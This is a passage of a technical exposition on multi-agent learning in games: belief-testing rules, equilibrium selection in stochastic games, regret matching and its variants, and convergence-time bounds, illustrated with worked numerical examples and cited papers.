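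Player 1 can gain from a subtler departure. Suppose player 1 follows the rule but replaces a payoff of 0.9 with 1, a payoff of 0.7 with 0.1, and the two lower payoffs with 0. The total is then 1 when player 1 alone defects, 0.9 when player 2 alone defects, 0.8 when both cooperate and 0.3 when both defect. As ε shrinks, the players spend nearly all rounds with player 1 defecting and player 2 cooperating, so player 1's actual payoff is 0.9 and player 2's is 0. This is an example of a weakness that Shah and Marden proved for all payoff-only rules of this kind. The rule therefore suits machines with a single owner better than players with their own interests.

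Self-interested players can sometimes sustain cooperation as an equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose each player cooperates only if both did so in the last round, and discounts payoffs by a factor of γ per round. A player who defects gains 0.2 now but loses 0.4 in every later round. Defecting brings no net gain if γ is at least 1/3.

*Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games* (Jindani, 2022) studies how two players can learn strategies that depend on recent play. The players test their beliefs about each other's strategy and experiment at rates that depend on their payoffs. According to *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025), this leads to Pareto-efficient equilibria of the repeated game. Neither player can then gain by departing from the learned strategy, whereas under Marden, Young and Pao's rule each could earn more by defecting against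 a cooperator. These equilibria do not by themselves stop someone from manipulating the learning process.

### The highest payoff for the worst-off player

Yang and Wu extended belief testing to one-shot games with any number of players, and Wang and Wu then extended it to games with a changing state. In both versions, players divide time into long epochs. Each epoch in Wang and Wu's version has four steps.

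1. Everyone plays a fixed strategy and observes the others' actions, or noisy signals of them.
2. Each player decides at random whether to test their belief about the others' strategies against these observations.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ε^f(V). Here V is the discounted payoff that the player expects, and f is an increasing function with positive values.
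4. Each player adopts a smooth best reply to their belief, which gives better actions a higher probability, as in log-linear learning.

If every player's beliefs are close to the truth and every player plays close to a best reply, the players are at an approximate equilibrium. This equilibrium may be mixed, so the rule also works in games without a pure equilibrium. Apart from rare testing errors, the players leave the equilibrium only when someone explores despite having passed the test. Players with low payoffs explore in this way most often.

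In the three-by-three game, let f(V) = V and ε = 0.1. At BB, player 2 earns 2 and explores after about one passed test in 100. At AA, each player earns 3 and explores after about one in 1,000. At CC, player 1 earns 4 and explores after about one in 10,000, while player 2 explores far less often. The mixed equilibria do not change the result, because the worst-off player in each earns at most 3.5.

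When a single player explores, the new belief may change that player's actions so much that all the other players' beliefs fail their tests too. They then draw new beliefs, and play can move to any equilibrium. The resistance to leaving an equilibrium is therefore the lowest f(V) among the players there, whichever equilibrium they reach next. A resistance tree includes this resistance once for every equilibrium except its root, so the tree with the lowest total resistance is rooted at the equilibrium with the highest resistance to leaving.

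The choice of f determines which player the rule favours. In Yang and Wu's example, two players want to go out together. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 at the opera, 1 and 2 at football, and 0 each if they go separately. If both use f(V) = V, the lowest value is 1 at either pure equilibrium, and both equilibria are stochastically stable. If player 2 uses V − 0.1 instead, the lowest value is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at football, so only football is stochastically stable. Player 2 gets the outcome they prefer by being slightly harder to satisfy, so self-interested players have a reason to misstate how satisfied they are.

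This preference is weak unless exploration is extremely rare. Ignoring constant factors, the odds of football against the opera are ε^(−0.1) to 1, so odds of 10 to 1 require ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The tests also need long epochs. Wang and Wu's bound on the epoch length grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but it becomes very large if some actions are rarely played, which happens when players nearly always choose best replies.

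### When the players are firms

An outcome that is good for the players can be bad for others. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms with no production costs choose whole-number outputs, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Cournot–Nash equilibrium) | 4 | 16 |
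| 3 (highest joint profit) | 6 | 18 |

If both firms produce 3, either can earn 20 in one round by producing 4. But if both respond to any such departure by producing 4 for two rounds, the firm that departed gains 2 at first and then loses 2 in each of those rounds, so departing is unprofitable if γ is above 0.62. Patient firms that remember two rounds therefore have an equilibrium of the repeated game in which each earns 18.

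Producing 4 in every round is still an equilibrium too, but Wang and Wu's rule favours the one whose lowest profit is highest. They prove that every stochastically stable outcome gives the lowest-earning firm more than the lowest Cournot–Nash profit, under these conditions:

- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more than its Cournot–Nash profit.
- The firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe outputs accurately.
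- They all use the same f and suitable learning settings.

If the firms are identical, each earns more than at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, and their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn with equal outputs. In the example, customers then buy about 6 units at a price of 6 instead of 8 units at a price of 4. If the firms differ, the theorem compares only the lowest profits, so a firm that did well at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium could earn less.

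Remembering more rounds never lowers the selected minimum profit, as measured by the firms' beliefs, because the firms can ignore the extra rounds. The actual minimum can fall slightly if those beliefs are slightly wrong.

No firm has to aim for joint profit, but the learning process requires much coordination. The firms must hold their strategies fixed during the same epochs and repeatedly restart the game together. They must also know how profits and signals depend on outputs. With seven output levels and two remembered rounds, each firm in the example needs a belief about its rival for each of 2,451 possible histories. The theorem therefore does not show that today's pricing software colludes, although Wang and Wu cite simulations in which Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sustained collusion.

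### Games with a changing state

In a stochastic game, actions affect both the current payoffs and the state in which the players act next. A robot that drives fast, for example, earns more now but may start the next task with an empty battery. We can treat each state as a stage game whose payoffs include the expected value of later rounds. That value depends on how the players will act later, so the stage games change as the players learn.

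Logit-Q dynamics, which Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023) present in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, combine log-linear learning with Q-learning. In each state, the players use log-linear learning and gradually update their estimates of each action profile's value. The updates shrink over time, so the stage games change slowly enough for log-linear learning to adapt. If all players have the same payoffs, they come close to the highest common payoff. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022) presents an earlier version for the same kind of game. The 2023 paper also proves convergence when the payoffs in each state form a potential game, but only if a single player controls how the state changes.

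*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) uses backward induction for games with a fixed number of stages. The last stage is an ordinary game, so any rule from the earlier sections favours its usual outcome there. As the players' estimates of the last stage's value settle, the stage before it also becomes an ordinary game, and so on back to the first stage. The selected outcome depends on the rule used within each stage, and that rule's conditions, such as interdependence, must hold for the game in every state.

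In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, two hunters could each catch a hare alone or work together for two stages to catch a stag, which gave each of them a payoff of 3.75. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning led mostly to hares, and Marden, Young and Pao's rule led mostly to the stag. This flexibility requires each player to observe everyone's actions and store a value for every action profile. With ten players and two actions each, every player must store 1,024 values per state and stage, even if the rule uses only a player's own payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove what happens in the long run but not how long it takes.

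Players need to observe much less if they can send each other one bit. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), each player draws a random strategy, which gives an action for every state, and mostly follows it for a whole phase. The player then estimates the payoffs of this strategy and of a best reply. If the difference is within a chosen tolerance, the player signals "content" with a probability that rises with the strategy's payoff. Otherwise the player signals "discontent".

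The players signal independently, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add, as they do in Marden, Young and Pao's rule. All players are therefore content most often at the approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Each player counts how often each of their own strategies received unanimous approval, and eventually plays the one with the highest count.

A designer can change the aim without changing the rest of the method. In the three-by-three game, the method selects BB with a tolerance of zero and CB with a tolerance above 2. If players signal according to the logarithm of their payoffs, the method maximises the product of payoffs instead of the sum. With a tolerance of zero, it then selects CC, where the product is 28, compared with 20 at BB.

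Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the total welfare lost over T rounds is the sum of a term that grows with the logarithm of T and a term proportional to T times the rate at which players act randomly within a phase. The proof assumes a single best equilibrium and sufficiently accurate estimates. In simulations with three players, three states and three actions, the strategies the players would have chosen approached the best equilibrium's welfare. But the players explored for a million phases of 250 rounds, enough to try each of the 19,683 combinations of strategies about 50 times. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players and states, so this kind of search suits only small games.

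| Method | Outcome favoured | What each player must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-Q dynamics | Nearly the highest common payoff in teams | The state, everyone's actions and own payoffs |
| Backward induction | Depends on the rule used in each stage | The state, everyone's actions and own payoffs |
| Single-bit feedback | Highest chosen welfare among approximate pure equilibria | The state, own payoffs and one bit from each other player |
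| Belief testing | Highest value for the worst-off player among approximate equilibria | The state and signals that reveal the others' strategies |

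## Regret matching and how to make it settle on one equilibrium

Regret matching has no β or ε to set. Each player keeps a running total for every action of how much more they would have earned by always playing it, and favours the actions with the highest totals. Players need counterfactual payoffs, as in log-linear learning, but they can all move in every round. But the original theorems cover only average play, so a designer has to modify the rule slightly to make players settle at a pure equilibrium.

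### The rule

After t rounds, a player's average regret for action k is

R(k) = (1/t) · Σ [payoff k would have given in that round − payoff received],

where the sum covers all t rounds. In the next round, the player chooses k with probability

p(k) = max{R(k), 0} / Σ max{R(j), 0},

where this sum covers all of the player's actions j. If no action has positive regret, the formula gives no answer and the designer has to pick a default, such as repeating the last action or choosing at random.

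The table follows the A/B game from a mismatch. It uses total regret, which gives the same probabilities as average regret.

| Round | Profile | Player 1's regret for A and B | Player 2's regret for A and B | Chance that each plays A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | 0, 20 | 30, 0 | 0%, 100% |
| 2 | BA | 30, 20 | 30, 20 | 60%, 60% |
| 3 | AA | 30, −10 | 30, −10 | 100%, 100% |
| 4 | AA | 30, −40 | 30, −40 | 100%, 100% |

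In round 1, player 1 gets 30 and would have got 50 from B, while player 2 gets 10 and would have got 40 from A. Each has positive regret for only one action, so both switch and mismatch again. After round 2, both players regret not playing A more than they regret not playing B, and each chooses A with probability 30/50.

AA, the outcome shown for round 3, has a 36% chance. It lowers both players' regret for B to −10, and they play A from then on. BB has a 16% chance and lowers their regret for A from 30 to 10. If they then play BB again, which has a 4/9 chance, they play B from then on. In the remaining 48% of cases, they mismatch a third time and keep searching.

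The units of payoff don't matter. Multiplying a player's payoffs by ten multiplies all of that player's regrets by ten and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Comparing actions in pairs

The name "regret matching" also refers to a different rule, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Suppose a player last played j. Their regret for another action k is how much more they would have earned in total by playing k in every past round in which they played j, divided by the number of all past rounds. They switch to k with probability equal to this regret divided by a constant μ, and otherwise repeat j.

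The constant μ must be large enough that a player always has some chance of repeating their last action. According to Talebi, it should exceed 2M(m − 1), where m is the number of actions and M is the largest payoff in absolute value. In the A/B game this bound is 100. With μ = 200, player 1 switches away from AB with probability 20/200 = 10% and player 2 with probability 30/200 = 15%. The chance that exactly one of them switches, so that they match, is therefore 22%.

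Players must have some chance of repeating their last action. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that if players switched whenever they had positive regret, two players in a coordination game could alternate between the two mismatches forever.

When everyone uses this pairwise rule, joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. The simpler rule guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria, but a player with ten actions stores only 10 running totals instead of 90.

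Neither result implies that play settles. Hart and Mas-Colell note that players without positive regrets stop switching under the pairwise rule, so the frequencies of play either converge to a pure equilibrium or keep leaving the set of correlated equilibria. When Talebi ran the rule on matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approached equilibrium, but the frequencies over windows of 200 rounds remained unstable.

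### Why regret vanishes

The proof builds on Blackwell's approachability theorem, which gives conditions under which a player can steer the average of a list of payoffs towards a target set, whatever the opponents do. Here the list contains the player's regrets, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry.

After round 2 in the table, player 1's total regrets are 30 for A and 20 for B, so under the simpler rule player 1 plays A with probability 30/(30 + 20) = 0.6.

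- If player 2 plays A, player 1 expects 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28. The regret for A rises by 40 − 28 = 12 on average, and the regret for B changes by 10 − 28 = −18.
- If player 2 plays B, player 1 expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38. The regret for A changes by −8 on average, and the regret for B by 12.

If we multiply each change by the corresponding current regret and add the results, we get 30 × 12 − 20 × 18 = 0 in the first case and −30 × 8 + 20 × 12 = 0 in the second. The sum is always zero because the probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets.

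The expected change is at right angles to the vector of positive regrets. So, by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of this vector grows on average by at most the squared length of the step in each round. No step in the A/B game is longer than 30, so after t rounds the expected squared length is at most 900t and the expected total regret is at most 30√t. The expected average regret is therefore at most 30/√t, which goes to zero.

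This argument holds whatever the other players do, so a player who follows the simpler rule has vanishing regret even if the others are faulty or hostile. However, an opponent who knows that a player is using the pairwise rule can keep that player's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give a third procedure that makes a player's pairwise regrets vanish even against such opponents, but the player has to solve a system of linear equations in every round.

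### Zero regret away from equilibrium

Players can have no regret and still do badly. Marden shows this with a game in which three players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses M1, M2 or M3.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays M1 | Player 3 plays M2 | Player 3 plays M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and L | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| D and R | −2 | 0 | 2 |
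| U and R, or D and L | 1 for one pair, −1 for the other | 0 | 1 for one pair, −1 for the other |

The pure equilibria are (U, L, M1) and (D, R, M3), both with payoff 2. Suppose the players spend half their rounds at (U, L, M2) and half at (D, R, M2), earning 0 in every round. If player 3 had always played M1, it would have earned 2 in half the rounds and −2 in the other half, for an average of 0. The same holds for M3. Players 1 and 2 could not have changed anything, because M2 gives 0 whatever they do. So no player has any regret, although player 3 could have earned 2 in every round by playing M1 against (U, L) and M3 against (D, R).

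The pairwise rule's guarantee also allows this outcome. Player 3 always plays M2, so the regret for replacing M2 with another action equals the regret for always playing that action. The distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium as well as a coarse correlated equilibrium.

In some games, the pairwise comparison does help. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a two-player game with these common payoffs:

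| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | −4 | −1 | −2 |

B is always better than C, and once we remove C, A is always better than B, so AA is the only equilibrium, with a payoff of 2. If the players divide their rounds equally among AA, BB and CC, they average 0. Against the same moves, always playing A would have averaged −1/3, always playing B 0, and always playing C −7/3. Neither player has positive regret, even though both choose C in a third of the rounds. Their pairwise regret is positive, because replacing every C with B would have given a player −1 instead of −2 in those rounds.

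These examples show that players can have vanishing regret and still get poor outcomes. They don't show that regret matching leads to such outcomes, and in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game it does not.

### The link to fictitious play

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in the long run regret matching comes close to fictitious play, in which players choose best replies to the past frequencies of play. Regret-matching players choose only actions with positive regret. If a player's largest average regret is 0.1, the best fixed action would have earned 0.1 a round more than the player did. Any other action with positive regret would also have earned more than the player did, so it is within 0.1 a round of the best. Since the largest regret goes to zero, the players' actions become ever closer to best replies to past play.

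Many convergence results for continuous-time fictitious play therefore carry over to regret matching in two-player games. If such a game has an exact or weighted potential, each player's long-run frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria, and average payoffs approach equilibrium payoffs. If players can solve the game by repeatedly removing dominated actions, like the one above, the frequencies converge to its only equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell had already proved a result for two-player potential games, in both continuous and discrete time, in *Regret-Based Continuous-Time Dynamics*.

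When play proceeds in separate rounds, regret matching can do better than ordinary fictitious play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a coordination game in which fictitious play keeps two players mismatched forever, with an average regret of at least 0.58. This can't happen under regret matching, which drives average regret to zero.

Players also settle on a strict equilibrium once they have played it often enough. Suppose the players in the A/B game start from a mismatch. Each AA round lowers both players' total regret for B by 30, and no other round raises it by more than 20. Once AA makes up more than 40% of the rounds played, both regrets for B are negative, and the players repeat AA forever. The threshold for BB is 60%.

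These theorems do not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Frequencies can approach a mixed equilibrium, such as the one in the A/B game where each player chooses A in 40% of rounds. The proof also fails for three or more players, except in games where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. It fails because each player responds to the joint past play of all the others, and the theory behind the proof does not cover such responses. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) describes convergence to Nash equilibria in potential games as a problem that had been open for two decades, and shows that the plain rule can be exponentially slow even with two players.

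### Discounting old regrets and adding inertia

In 2007 Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma avoided the problem by changing the rule so that players gradually forget old regrets and sometimes repeat their last action regardless of regret.

```
Settings: discount ρ, inertia ω

In each round, each player does the following.

With probability ω, repeat the last action.
Otherwise:
    if any actions have positive regret,
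        play one of them, with probability
        proportional to its regret
    if none do, play any action, picked at random

Then, for every action k:
    gain = payoff k would have given − payoff received
    regret(k) = (1 − ρ)·regret(k) + ρ·gain
```

With ρ = 0.1, a round loses half its weight after about seven more rounds, so players respond mainly to what the others have done recently.

Suppose players in the A/B game start at AB with ρ = 0.1 and ω = 0.5. Player 1 has a regret of 2 for B, and player 2 has a regret of 3 for A. Each switches with probability 0.5, so they reach AA with probability 0.25, BB with probability 0.25, and another mismatch with probability 0.5.

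If they reach AA, player 2's only positive regret is for A, but player 1 has no positive regret and may pick B at random. Player 1 then loses a payoff of 30 and has a regret of 3 for A. If player 1 goes back to A in the next round, both players have positive regret only for A and stay at AA permanently.

The theorem guarantees that play settles at a pure equilibrium with probability one in every weakly acyclic game where no player is ever indifferent between two of their own actions, given the others' actions. Marden adds that the condition on indifference can be replaced by requiring all pure equilibria to be strict. Players need not choose actions in proportion to regret, as long as the probabilities vary continuously with the regrets and are positive for exactly those actions with positive regret.

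The proof has three main steps.

1. A player who plays an action with positive regret will do so in every later round. Playing an action multiplies its regret by 1 − ρ, which leaves it positive, and the player can switch only to another action with positive regret.
2. Suppose the players repeat a profile that is not an equilibrium for long enough. Old regrets fade, and any action that would improve on the profile acquires positive regret. There is then a fixed chance that one player switches to such an action while inertia keeps the others in place. A series of these switches can follow an improvement path to a pure equilibrium, which exists because the game is weakly acyclic.
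3. Once the players have repeated a strict equilibrium for long enough, all other actions have negative regret, and nobody ever leaves.

As in the proof for the two-round rule, this sequence always has some minimum chance of happening, so it eventually does. Discounting matters because, if all rounds had equal weight, the number of repetitions needed to outweigh the past would grow with the length of the history.

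The proof gives no useful estimate of the waiting time. In the A/B game with ρ = 0.1, the proof's formula for "long enough" gives 18 rounds. With ω = 0.5, the chance that inertia alone makes both players repeat a profile for that long is about 1 in 17 billion. Players usually don't need such a run, since they can also repeat a profile when their regrets favour it.

Players converged much faster in Marden's simulations of the three-player game. With an inertia of 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the players reached a pure equilibrium in every run, and in a typical run they settled at (D, R, M3) within 300 rounds. Players 1 and 2 are indifferent when player 3 chooses M2, but both pure equilibria are strict, so the alternative condition applies.

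Both equilibria in that game give a payoff of 2, so it doesn't matter which one the players reach. But in general, the rule does not select for the equilibrium with the highest potential or total payoff. The players in the A/B game can settle at either AA or BB, and the cameras in the earlier example with areas X, Y and Z can settle on covering a value of 11 when 18 is possible. Play then stops changing, so waiting longer does not help. A designer who wants the best equilibrium has to restart the players from different profiles or use a rule that selects for it.

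In the closely related *joint strategy fictitious play*, each player chooses the action that would have earned the most on average against the others' past joint moves, which is also the action with the highest regret. Marden proves that with inertia, play settles at a pure equilibrium in potential games without indifference, even if players do not discount the past.

### Remembering only the last few rounds

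Players can also drop old regrets completely. In *Regret Matching with Finite Memory*, Saran and Serrano (2010) study players who use the pairwise rule but remember only the last m rounds. They prove that play settles at a pure equilibrium with probability one in every weakly acyclic game, without any condition on ties. Their definition of weakly acyclic is slightly broader than usual, because it allows several players to switch at once if each would gain by switching alone.

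The reason is easier to see with finite memory. The pairwise rule always leaves some chance that everyone repeats their last action, so the same profile can fill the whole memory. Once it does, a player's regret for another action equals what they would gain by switching to it now. If the profile is a pure equilibrium, nobody has positive regret, so everyone keeps playing it. Otherwise someone may make an improving switch, and the players can repeat the new profile until it fills their memory. As with discounting, the equilibrium they reach depends on the initial history and on chance, so the designer does not control it.

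Outside weakly acyclic games, forgetting can cost players the guarantee of reaching correlated equilibria. Saran and Serrano give this example, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 0, 20 | 50, 15 | 60, 20 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 10, 30 | 40, 35 | 60 + ε, 25 |

In the only correlated equilibrium, player 1 mixes equally between U and D, and player 2 between L and C. But players with finite memory spend nearly all their rounds at (U, R) if ε is small enough, because player 1 would gain only ε by switching from U and the rule makes switches rare when regrets are small.

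At (U, R), player 1 can gain only ε by switching and player 2 cannot gain at all, so (U, R) is an approximate pure equilibrium. A designer who is satisfied with approximate equilibria may not mind that the profile is far from the exact correlated equilibrium.

### Estimating regret from payoffs alone

All the versions so far require counterfactual payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's modified regret matching replaces them with estimates. To judge what action k would have earned in the rounds when the player chose j, the player uses the payoffs from rounds in which they actually played k. The estimated regret for playing j instead of k is

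(1/t) · [Σ (p(j)/p(k)) · payoff − Σ payoff],

where the first sum covers the rounds in which the player chose k, the second covers those in which the player chose j, and p(j) and p(k) are the probabilities that the player gave the two actions in the round concerned. The ratio corrects for the fact that the player may have chosen one action much more often than the other.

Suppose player 1 in the A/B game chooses A with probability 0.8 for 100 rounds, while player 2 plays A in 30% of rounds. Player 1 plays A 80 times, with an average payoff of 33, and B 20 times, with an average payoff of 38. The ratio of the probabilities is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the first sum is 4 × 20 × 38 = 3,040 and the second is 80 × 33 = 2,640. The estimated regret is (3,040 − 2,640)/100 = 4. This equals the true regret because player 2 played A in 30% of rounds whichever action player 1 chose.

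In a real run the estimate is noisy, especially for actions that the player rarely tries. If player 1 chose B with probability 1%, each payoff from B would count 99 times, and one lucky round could make the estimated regret far too large. Players therefore have to keep trying every action to get payoffs to estimate from.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that every limit point of the joint frequencies of play is a correlated equilibrium. Babichenko's theorem rules out a version that always settles at a pure equilibrium when players observe only their own payoffs. Adding discounting and inertia does not remove this limit, because Marden's proof assumes that players know exactly what each of their other actions would have earned.

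## How fast regret matching reaches equilibrium

For two decades, nobody knew whether players who all use regret matching reach a Nash equilibrium in every potential game. Earlier theorems covered only average play between two players or changed the rule. In 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues largely answered the question by proving that players who reset negative regrets to zero reach an approximate equilibrium in a moderate number of rounds, but players using the plain rule can need exponentially many. They left open whether the plain rule always leads to equilibrium eventually.

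In these results, each player learns the expected payoff of every action against the others' current mixed strategies, rather than its payoff against the actions the others happen to draw, so the process is deterministic.

### Resetting negative regrets

The modified rule is called regret matching plus. Oskari Tammelin introduced it in 2014 to solve large card games, and it became a central component of leading poker programs.

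```
In each round, each player does the following.

If any regrets are positive:
    give each action a probability
    proportional to its regret
otherwise, keep the last probabilities

Then, for every action k:
    gain = average payoff of k − average payoff received
    regret(k) = max{regret(k) + gain, 0}
```

The plain rule lacks the "max" in the last line, so regrets can fall below zero. Suppose a player has two actions, the first paying 1 with regret −R and the second paying 0 with regret R. Under the plain rule, the player chooses the second action with certainty and earns nothing. The regret for the first action rises by 1 each round, so the player waits about R rounds before trying it. Under regret matching plus, the first action's regret would start at 0 instead of −R, and after one round the player would choose that action with probability 1/(R + 1).

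The positive regret R also slows both rules, because shifting all the probability takes about 2R further rounds. But positive regrets stay small. With two actions and payoffs that differ by at most 1, they cannot exceed 141 after 10,000 rounds, while a negative regret can reach −10,000.

### The proof for players who take turns

The simplest theorem assumes that players take turns in a fixed order, and that a player updates on their turn only if a best reply would earn over δ more than their current average payoff. A round is one turn for each player. Each player has at most m actions, payoffs differ by at most 1, and Φ is the difference between the highest and lowest potential. The proof has three steps.

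1. **Each update helps.** If a player could gain g by switching to a best reply, one update raises their average payoff by at least g²/S, where S is the sum of their regrets after the update. The regret for the best reply rises by g, which shifts a probability of roughly g/S towards it, and each unit of probability shifted gains roughly g. In the example above, g is 1 and S is R + 1, so the gain is exactly 1/(R + 1).
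2. **Regret grows slowly.** By the right-angle argument from the previous section, the squared length of the list of regrets grows by at most m per round. Its length after t rounds is therefore at most √(mt), which limits S to m√t.
3. **The potential runs out.** Only one player moves at a time, so the potential rises by as much as that player's payoff. If someone can still gain more than δ in each of T rounds, the potential rises by at least δ²/(m√t) in round t. These amounts add up to at least δ²√T/m, which cannot exceed Φ.

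The players therefore reach an approximate equilibrium within

1 + (mΦ)²/δ⁴

rounds. With two actions, Φ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 40,001 rounds. The number of players matters only through Φ, which can be as large as the number of players. For 18 players with Φ = 18, the bound is about 13 million.

The second step links regret to distance from equilibrium. These are unrelated in general, since players can have no regret while far from equilibrium. If regrets grew in proportion to t, the guaranteed gains would sum to only a multiple of log T, and the bound would be exponential.

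Discounting gives a better bound by limiting regrets directly. If players multiply all their regrets by 1 − γ after every update, S never exceeds m/√γ, and the players need at most 1 + mΦ/(δ²√γ) rounds.

### Why regret stays bounded

Anagnostides and colleagues also asked whether regret grows like √t in potential games. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* that it does not when players take turns.

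Their proof keeps a term that the earlier proof discarded. Whenever an update increases the length of a player's regret vector, the player's average payoff also rises, by at least the increase in length divided by √(m − 1). These payoff gains together cannot exceed Φ. If a player starts with zero regrets, the length of their regret vector therefore never exceeds √(m − 1)·Φ, however many rounds they play. In the A/B game this limit is 30, whereas the general bound on total regret is 30√t.

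Replacing m√t with this limit in the third step gives a bound proportional to 1/δ² without discounting. The table uses two actions and Φ = 1.

| Rule, with players taking turns | Bound on rounds | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching plus, 2025 proof | 1 + (mΦ)²/δ⁴ | 40,001 | 400 million |
| Discounted version, γ = 0.1 | 1 + mΦ/(δ²√γ) | 633 | 63,246 |
| Regret matching plus, 2026 proof | 1 + √(m(m − 1))·Φ²/δ² | 142 | 14,143 |

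The players have to know δ in advance to decide when to update. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana remove this requirement by having the players halve δ each time a full round passes without an update. The players would then need a way to know that nobody had updated, which a designer can provide easily in a simulation but not always in the field.

Players can also update on every turn, regardless of how much they would gain. The bound is then still proportional to 1/δ², but its constant can be very large if a player's first positive regrets are tiny.

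### Simultaneous updates

When players update together, each calculates a gain against strategies that the others are about to change. Suppose the players in the A/B game start at AB with no regrets. If they take turns and player 1 goes first, player 1 switches to B and they stay at BB. If player 2 goes first, they stay at AA. If they update together, they first swap actions and then approach AA:

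| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's chance of playing A | 100% | 0% | 60% | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Player 2's chance of playing A | 0% | 100% | 60% | 71% | 93% | 100% |

The potential did not rise in the first update, so the proof for players who take turns no longer works. Anagnostides and colleagues get around this in three ways:

- **Symmetric games with identical starting strategies.** The players always make the same change, so they behave like a single player climbing one function. The 2025 bound is proportional to 1/δ⁴, and the 2026 article improves this to 1/δ².
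- **Large starting regrets.** If every player starts with regrets above a certain threshold, each update changes the probabilities only slightly, and the players' simultaneous changes hardly interfere. The bound is proportional to 1/δ⁴ in any potential game.
- **Zero starting regrets.** If players update only when they can gain more than δ, their regrets eventually grow large enough for the same argument. The bound is proportional to 1/δ⁸, or 100 million for δ = 0.1 before any constants.

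The 2026 improvement does not extend to simultaneous updates in general potential games.

### A staircase that traps the plain rule

Plain regret matching has no comparable guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it can need m^Ω(m) rounds in a two-player identical-interest game with m actions each, which means at least m raised to some fixed multiple of m. They adapted the game from *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023). With four actions, both players receive these payoffs:

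| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 4** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column. From the 1 in the corner, player 1 can move to row 4 to get 2, and player 2 can then move to column 4 to get 3. Player 1 then moves to row 2 for 4, player 2 to column 2 for 5, player 1 to row 3 for 6, and player 2 to column 3 for 7. At each step only one player can improve, and only with one action. Players who take turns playing best replies reach 7 after six switches.

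Under plain regret matching, the players climb the same staircase much more slowly. If they start in the corner with zero regrets and update together, they spend this long on each step:

| Payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 6 | 25 | 133 | 810 |

The players mix for a few rounds between steps and settle on 7 in round 990. The last step is slow because column 3 gave a payoff of zero while player 1 was in the other rows. By the time player 1 has fully moved to row 3, player 2's regret for column 3 is about −809, and it rises by only 1 a round. Under regret matching plus, that regret would never have fallen below zero, and the players would settle on 7 in round 18.

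Each step takes several times as long as the one before, and the multiple grows. With six actions, the staircase goes up to 11 and takes more than four million rounds. The problem remains when players take turns. It also remains when they start from uniformly random choices, a case for which Anagnostides and colleagues build a modified game.

Average regret can be close to zero while the players are still far from a Nash equilibrium. After 900 rounds in the four-action game, neither player has an average regret above 0.003, yet player 2 could gain 1 immediately by switching to column 3. Low average regret shows only that average play is close to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which it approaches quickly. A designer who monitors only regret could therefore stop the learning process much too early.

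### What kind of equilibrium the players reach

The fast bounds guarantee an approximate equilibrium, which need not be pure. In the A/B game, if both players start by choosing A with probability 0.41 and update only for gains above 1, neither ever changes that probability, because each could gain only about 0.3. They keep choosing different actions in 48% of rounds. Players who start at exactly 0.4 would stay there even if they updated on every turn.

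Like the version with inertia, the rule can settle at either AA or BB. From AB, the order of turns determined which one it reached, but the starting probabilities can also determine this. If both players update together, they move to AA in the next round when both start at 50%, and to BB when both start at 30%.

Average counterfactual payoffs are also hard to obtain. A driver would need to know every other driver's probabilities, or average the travel times on all roads over many days while everyone kept their probabilities fixed.

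### Exponential weights

The main alternative to regret matching is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights. Each player chooses action k with a probability proportional to

exp(η × total payoff that k would have earned so far),

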